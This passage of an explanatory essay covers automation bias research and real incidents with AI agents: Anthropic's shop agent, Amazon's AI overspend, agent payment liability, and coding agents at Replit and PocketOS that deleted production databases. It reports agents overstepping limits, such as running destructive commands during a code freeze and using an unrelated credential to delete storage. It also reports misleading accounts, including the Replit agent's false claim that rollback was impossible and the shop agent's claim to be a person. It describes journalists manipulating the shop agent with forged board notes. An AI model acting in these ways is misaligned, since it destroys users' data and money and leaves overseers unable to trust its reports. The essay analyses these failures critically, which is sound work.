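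Explaining the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third. Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" made a statistically reliable difference on its own. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them and they have to watch the gauges constantly.

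Teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error, according to the published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. If two people each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. Skitka had considered that working with someone else might help, because people sometimes perform better in front of others, or hurt, because they tend to make less effort when they share a task.

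The result is weaker evidence against using a dedicated observer, such as a second person in a test car with no other duties, because the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. The 1993 experiment had already shown how much a competing task matters. An experiment of this size could also have missed a modest benefit.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it does not show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful, since careful people may be more inclined to feel responsible. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors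 when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment with pilots may have shown no such effect because professional pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

### What the reviews concluded

In their review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

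Taken literally, that conclusion is compatible with Skitka's results, since even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training can still help, although the conclusion is easily misread as denying this. An organisation benefits from cutting commission errors by a third, but it should not rely on training to deal with problems that the machine fails to report.

Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. A person may follow wrong advice without looking at the evidence against it, which is close to complacency. Others see that evidence but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Requiring people to open the right screen can help those who would not otherwise look, but it does little for those who look and do not notice.

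In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to examine how the degree of automation affects people. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also left people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, the second and third of the four stages into which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task.

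A designer who has software present information without recommending what to do, for instance by highlighting a suspicious payment, gives up some routine performance but keeps the person better prepared for a failure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how serious each failure is. Eighteen experiments are also a small basis for a general rule, especially as they used different tasks and measures.

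### Is complacency a real cause?

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show complacency. Checking takes time, so it can be rational to check a reliable machine less. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error takes an hour to repair. Checking every result then saves time only if the machine errs more often than once in 60 results. If it errs once in 1,000, an operator who stops checking saves 1,000 minutes for every 60 spent on repairs. That operator will miss every error, and someone who counts only missed errors cannot distinguish this sensible policy from carelessness.

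Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that even someone who looks at a display as often as is ideal will miss a failure that begins and ends between two looks. They held that researchers can call people complacent only after measuring how often they looked, working out how often they should have looked, and finding a shortfall. Experiments that recorded only detected failures had not done this.

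Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept of complacency. An investigator may attribute a missed alarm to complacency when the missed alarm is the only evidence of it. This explanation renames the event without identifying its cause, and no observation could prove it wrong. It can also end an inquiry before anyone has asked why the person's attention was elsewhere.

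In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness. They argued that these are more than names for a bad outcome, because researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to predict it. That argument applies to complacency only where a study has directly measured how operators check the automation.

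*Does automation bias decision-making?* assigned the aid at random and gave both groups the same six unannounced events. The difference between 3% and 41% is therefore an effect of the aid, whatever we call the state of mind behind it.

Skitka's measurements also give some reason to doubt that that behaviour was sensible. If the aided students had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on something more useful, they should have kept the symbol closer to its target. Their tracking was not significantly better than the other group's, and they found the experiment just as difficult. They did answer more of the ordinary events correctly, but they apparently had enough attention to spare to do that and still look at the gauges. On the other hand, students suffered no real loss when they missed an event, so they had little reason to try harder.

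*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to define ideal checking with a model that assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which weakens the argument that people with reliable automation were right to check it less. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with consistently, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if good experience had been making them complacent.

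The experiments therefore establish that a generally reliable aid makes people miss things they would otherwise see, but they establish the reason less firmly. Calling an individual complacent requires evidence of how much that person checked and how much checking the situation called for. The Tempe crash was unusual because a camera had recorded how long the driver looked away from the road.

### AI advice to doctors and civil servants

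Unlike the prompts in these early experiments, advice from a language model usually comes with reasons, and it can sound just as convincing when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested the effect of such advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

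Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other doctors. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases averaged about 23 points lower.

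Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from bad recommendations, not whether doctors would do better without AI. The doctors also worked from written case descriptions and could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. Still, the course did not protect them from the errors, which fits the earlier evidence that training is at best a partial remedy.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that found no sign of automation bias. Participants received a prediction and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The largest experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, in which the authorities had relied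 on a discriminatory algorithm. Those participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

This result contradicts the flight experiments less directly than it may seem to. Skitka and colleagues tested whether people follow a machine when better evidence contradicts it, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people give a machine more weight than a human adviser. Somebody who accepts advice too readily from both machines and humans would show automation bias in the first test but not in the second.

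### Checking a coding agent's work

People often check an AI agent's finished work without having followed how the agent did it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills could do this.

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a visible error that made the automatic checks fail, and one had a silent error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. They handed in each function once it had passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

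Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error than when they had missed it. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore tell a manager little about whether they had caught an error.

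#### Where the checks went wrong

The most informative part of the study traces how far participants got with each silent error:

| Step reached | Silent errors, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
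| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these steps.

Few participants accepted the code without checking it further. The largest loss came between the first two steps, because many of the checks could not have revealed the error. Some participants reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total would not be zero.

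In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it, much as people in the flight experiments sometimes looked at information without taking it in. Complacency, in the sense of too little checking, is therefore only part of the explanation. Participants did spend longer on the silent errors they recognised (10.8 minutes on average) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code.

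Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who know how to delegate to an agent are not necessarily better at judging what it produces.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measures was a reliable sign of good checking. The time participants spent not typing was more informative, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. It made up 62% of the task when they fixed the error and 43% when they missed it. Gaze may have been a poor guide because a programmer can look at the right line of code for a long time without understanding it.

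#### The effect of a visible failure

Several participants said that seeing the agent fail had made them more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

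The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the silent errors in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The difference in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but fading alertness does not easily explain a rate as low as one in 11. When the silent error came before the round's visible failure, participants fixed about two in five. If the effect of a visible failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. Chance, or something particular about those six people, may account for much of the gap.

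After seeing which of their first three functions were wrong, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent errors in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were more likely to recognise an error. Practice could also have contributed, since the study had no group that did the second round without seeing its first-round results.

#### Limits of the study

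The participants were aged 19 to 35 and worked on short exercises in which mistakes would not harm any users. One said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Moray and Inagaki would consider this behaviour reasonable, and the same person might check a payment system much more thoroughly.

The agent was also wrong on four of the six functions, often enough to give people plenty of reason to be suspicious. A more accurate agent would make fewer errors for them to miss but would also give them fewer reminders to check, so the 39% may be too high or too low for it.

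Every participant worked with an agent, and none reviewed the same code from a human colleague. Participants might have missed some of these errors whoever had written the code, so the study, unlike the 1999 experiment, cannot show that automation caused them to miss errors.

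## AI agents that buy, sell and spend

The programmers in that study could inspect an agent's code before they handed it in. An agent that runs a shop constantly makes small decisions about prices and stock, and a bad decision can lose money before anybody looks at it. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems.

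### What the shop agent controlled

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to order much more than the shop could hold, about 30 of each product in storage. It was also warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

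Claudius chose the products, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It ordered stock by emailing wholesalers, a role played by Andon Labs, whose staff also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Claudius kept notes on information such as its balance and expected cash flow.

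Unlike the repricing programs on Amazon, Claudius did not calculate prices from a formula, so a customer's message could change a price as easily as research could. This flexibility had some benefits. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also took up a suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order.

### How the shop lost money

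One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others followed with orders for metal objects. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, so it sold some for less than it had paid. Anthropic charted the shop's net value but did not state a total loss. The chart's steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it later sold below cost.

Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who asked for them, and let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Anthropic employees got 25% off, although by one employee's estimate they made up 99% of the customers. A shop that gives everyone 25% off has to mark its goods up by a third to recover what it paid for them. If an item cost $10 and Claudius priced it at $12.50, the discount would turn a $2.50 profit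 into a loss of about 62 cents.

When the employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

Other mistakes cost the shop sales or profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which staff could get for free from a refrigerator next to the shop. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

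On 31 March and 1 April 2025, Claude also wrote that it was a person and would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain this episode. It suspected that Claude had given the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree to requests.

### Newer models and better tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the experiment's second phase, describes a much healthier business. Anthropic replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a web browser, a system for tracking customers and orders, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

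Under new instructions, Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counted this among its most effective changes. As the second phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive, but this worked less well. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that every price had to have a profit margin of at least 50%. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers.

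One of Cash's messages also contained an error. It reported $2,649.20 of revenue against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Cash was poorly suited to catching Claudius's mistakes.

The second phase is good evidence that an agent can run such a shop better than Claudius first did. How much of the improvement came from newer models is unclear, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. All the models date from 2025, so the results may understate what a current agent could do.

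### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic next invited reporters at The Wall Street Journal to try to trick both the original and the improved version. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero. They first persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", and later showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved orders for a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

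The forged notes exploited a weakness that Anthropic's staff had already found. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. Anthropic's team had to give the job back to Cash.

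The reporters were trying to break the shop, so their success is little evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers. But a shop open to the public cannot choose its customers, and a few determined ones could be enough to empty it. One Amazon seller had reportedly made a living by manipulating competitors' repricing programs, but that took some skill, whereas Claudius's customers needed only a plausible story. Better models and tools had clearly improved Claudius's dealings with honest customers, but Anthropic still described it as vulnerable to dishonest ones.

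### Seventy-two eggs

An AI agent that ordered groceries for Matt Smith, who works at the investment firm Rebellionaire, included four cartons of 18 eggs in one order, although nobody was trying to trick it. In November 2026, Smith posted screenshots of a conversation with the agent about the order. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that the agent found no note explaining why it had chosen four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photograph of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent wrote that it must have added the eggs "without any reason".

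The agent's suggestion about the list was a plausible but false explanation of what went wrong, and the agent withdrew it only because Smith knew what he had written. The agent's explanations are therefore poor evidence of what caused a failure. A record of its actions made at the time would be more reliable.

The agent also said the eggs were in "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, Smith completed the purchase himself and had a chance to notice the cartons. He would then have made an omission error, in addition to the agent's mistake. The story rests on Smith's own post, and correct grocery orders rarely make the news, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

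### Amazon's $1.8 million overspend

An agent can also waste money just by running, because AI companies usually charge by the amount of text a model processes. On 30 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had spent $1.8 million using Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with products on its website. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), the project went 860% over budget, nobody detected the problem for five months, and the system failed anyway.

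The total was 860% over budget, or 9.6 times the planned amount, so Amazon had apparently planned to spend about $188,000. If spending was even over the five months, the project passed that amount in a little over two weeks. A limit that stopped the project at that point would have saved about $1.6 million, although it would not have made the system work.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, a summary of the same report, names no person or team responsible for monitoring the spending. Even an attentive manager might have struggled to do so, since a senior employee told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs". Two other projects also overspent. A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000 before anyone noticed more than two weeks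 later.

Senior engineers called these errors "catastrophically expensive" and said similar mistakes in ordinary software had been "trivially cheap". An inefficient program on a company's own servers may only take longer to finish, but every unnecessary request to a paid model adds to the bill. Amazon told PYMNTS that the cases were small, isolated and cherry-picked. That may be true, since the company runs many AI projects and the reports cover only three.

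Amazon's engineers were reportedly building safeguards, including automatic limits on AI use and tracking of costs as they arise. These fit the failure better than the tools sold by Amazon's own cloud business, such as cheaper models and discounts for processing requests in batches, which *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) says would have caught the problem. Those tools would have lowered the cost of each request, but they would not have alerted anyone that the project was over budget.

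### What a fixed limit would have stopped

Software could have blocked some of these errors without determining their cause, because the price or total was plainly out of bounds, but others involved normal amounts of money.

| Error | Fixed limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Claudius sells metal cubes below cost | A minimum price based on what the shop paid |
| Claudius gives discounts and free goods | The same minimum, applied after all discounts |
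| Reporters get every price cut to zero | The same minimum |
| Claudius approves a PlayStation 5 | A cap on the cost of one item |
| Amazon's project exceeds its budget | A cap on the project's total spending |
| An agent adds 72 eggs to a grocery order | A cap on quantity, or a very tight budget |
| Claudius tells customers to pay into a made-up account | None |
| Claudius and Cash agree to an illegal contract | None |

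A minimum price would have helped only if the checkout software enforced it. Cash's rule about 50% margins was an instruction from one agent to another, so customers could try to argue Claudius out of it. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have blocked those sales whatever customers said, provided that Claudius could not change the setting.

A hard limit on prices can still fail if it is based on the wrong number. Some employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price. A minimum based on what the shop paid for the bars would not prevent this if the price of gold had risen since then.

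A spending limit would have missed the illegal onion contract. An employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, and Cash approved a plan for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. The total was $260, a modest sum for a shop with a $15,000 revenue target. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum.

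Agents can also do harm without spending anything. Landymore mentions a man who said that Muse, Meta's personal agent, had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his house.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the customer's task.

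US rules limit what consumers lose through unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But the law may treat an agent's mistake as an authorised payment, because the customer gave the agent access to the account. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note from June, sets out how this depends on the type of payment:

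| Type of payment | Does the purchase count as authorised? | Who is likely to bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or other electronic transfer by a consumer | Yes, if the customer gave the agent the credentials, even if it exceeded its instructions | The customer |
| Consumer credit card | Arguably yes, but the customer can dispute goods they did not accept or did not receive as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
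| Business payment or any wire transfer | Generally yes, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The bank's customer |

The rule for debit payments applies to any "card, code, or other means of access" to the account, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. Customers who tell the bank that they have withdrawn the agent's permission can generally avoid responsibility for payments the agent makes afterward.

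Goodwin considers liability between customers and banks largely settled. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a banking trade group, says only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes and notes that federal regulators have issued no specific guidance. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same rules. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to be right for a customer who knowingly handed over a password, but without guidance, banks and customers can still dispute less clear cases.

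The trade group also warns that an agent looking for the lowest price might use a cheaper payment method, such as cryptocurrency, that leaves the customer with less protection if the purchase goes wrong. The major card networks voluntarily offer more protection than the law requires, and charge merchants fees that help cover the cost.

American Express has promised to cover some errors made by AI agents. In spring 2026, its *The next generation of commerce* described this as a future service. By 12 November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* had named the company as the only credit card provider offering such protection. Under the terms, the agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a record of what the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible. The company may reject claims that depend on subjective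 words such as "best". It could therefore judge a claim about the wrong size much more easily than one about a disappointing gift.

Disputes between customers and the companies that provide their agents are less settled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports researchers' concern about an agent that is told to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars and loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He writes that nobody currently has to repay the user. Goodwin says the user could still sue the provider for breaking its contract or exceeding its authority, but the result would depend on the facts.

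Those facts may be hard to interpret even with complete records. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets all the customer's stated conditions but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer never asked for a longer connection, but would reasonably expect a ticket they could use.

Visa now requires agent providers to verify the customer's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can record the limits a customer approved, but Luitel notes that it does not determine who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents like these to keep records in real time, but it would not expressly require records that connect the customer's instruction to the retailer's order and the final payment.

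British rules reduce the problem by requiring a person's "active consent" at the point of sale. The consumer group Which? gives this as the main reason fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in the UK. For Americans who use them, Kiplinger passes on advice to give the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. The customer might still have to pay for an unwanted shirt, but the agent could not spend more than the account holds.

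## AI coding agents that deleted live data

A coding agent connected to a company's database may be able to erase all of it with one command. Programmers usually guard against such accidents by running separate copies of a system. Customers use the production environment, which holds the live data, while programmers test changes in a development or staging environment, where a mistake should do no harm. In two well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, agents doing development work deleted production databases.

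### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, so users don't need to know how to program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) describes his posts about the project. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and expected to spend about $8,000 a month on it. A day later he complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports.

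Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to do nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent could reach this data because Replit used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin's company had not realised.

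The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. It wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work because every version of the database was gone. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide said rollbacks included database changes.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to hide the deletion, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information could easily produce a false answer with no intention to deceive. Either way, a user who believed the answer might have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

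Reports differ on some details. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* dates the deletion to 18 July, as most reports do, but quotes a post from that day in which Lemkin said it happened "yesterday". Lemkin said he had given the agent one instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects this instruction with the code freeze, whereas The Register mentions it alongside a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

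#### What Replit changed

In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. The company also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, improved its restore function and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

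The separate databases are the most important of these changes, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores the user's instructions. The planning mode gives less complete protection. SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a code freeze, and Lemkin had already seen the agent break another freeze on 20 July, seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce one.

Separating the databases also made recovery more complicated. According to Replit's later documentation, a rollback does not change any database unless the user chooses to include the development database. Restoring the production database requires a different procedure. A user who remembers that a rollback recovered Lemkin's data could therefore wrongly expect one to restore production data.

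### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following chain of events:

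1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises software to give another service commands. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
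4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage.
5. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database and also its backups, so both disappeared.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's most recent backup elsewhere was three months old.

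In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the request. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older interface where deletion was immediate. Railway had built that interface for programs that carry out commands somebody has already decided on, so it did not require confirmation.

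Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token's access. Crane wrote that customers could not, so each token gave complete control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

Even the narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, the restrictions limit where a token works rather than what its holder can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, the token had to work in production, where the database was. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have stopped the agent, and Crane asked for this kind of restriction.

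#### What Railway recovered

Crane first restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

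Railway did have separate backups at another site, kept in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. Finding out that the data still existed had therefore taken far longer than restoring it. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, which may have added to the confusion.

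Several reports of the incident conflict with these accounts:

- **Date:** Leib describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Crane's post of 25 April says it happened the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* also gives 24 April.
- **Length of the disruption:** OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, gives 30 hours. That was roughly how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post. If Railway restored the data on Sunday evening, PocketOS went without it for about two days.
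- **Permanent loss:** The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained after the recovery. Railway says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

It seems most likely that Railway recovered all the data. Crane publicly thanked the company for recovering it, and a three-month gap matches the situation before Railway stepped in.

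Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, including those requested by software. It also delays the deletion of backups. The company is separating backups from volumes, according to a later reply in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a thread on its support forum.

These changes do not cover every way to lose a database. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer whose data had been erased by a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that the PocketOS case was "very different" because the agent there had deleted the storage itself. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a customer reported that an agent had connected the production database to a new program, which overwrote the data. Railway's support bot answered that the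 company did not restore data after user-initiated actions.

#### Cursor's response

Cursor had made no public statement about PocketOS when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive published their reports. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. But a reply to a different customer in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about an agent that had deleted a user's Documents folder, says that the protection for outside files covers only Cursor's editing tools. An agent can still delete those files with a terminal command, and it does so without asking if the user has switched on automatic running.

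Cursor had an enforced limit, but it did not cover every way to cause the same result. Railway's 48-hour delay and Knight Capital's price control had the same weakness.

### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

A coding agent receives its instructions as text, along with the user's request, file contents and the results of earlier commands, and the model produces its next step from all of this. The instruction "Make no changes" makes a change less likely, but a command that violates it can still run unless the software has a separate check that compares commands with the instruction first. Repeating the instruction eleven times in capitals may lower the odds further, but it doesn't add such a check.

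An enforced permission works differently because other software checks the command against it when the command arrives. Replit could have enforced a freeze on the database by giving the agent a read-only account. The agent could still have sent a command to delete everything, but the database would have rejected it. Crane drew the same distinction when he wrote that system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, "are advisory, not enforcing".

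Written rules can also fail to cover the action that causes the damage. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the storage volume with a web request. A person would probably understand that the rule was meant to prevent any irreversible damage, but its wording did not mention storage.

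Features that look like hard limits sometimes fail as well. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

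Permissions cannot replace instructions altogether. An agent that maintains a staging environment may need permission to delete storage there, and access settings cannot determine which deletions are sensible. Instructions can guide that choice, but they are a poor safeguard where one wrong choice would destroy a business's records, because even a model that almost always follows instructions will occasionally fail to do so.

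### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents wrote admissions of fault. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Many news reports treated these statements as explanations of what went wrong.

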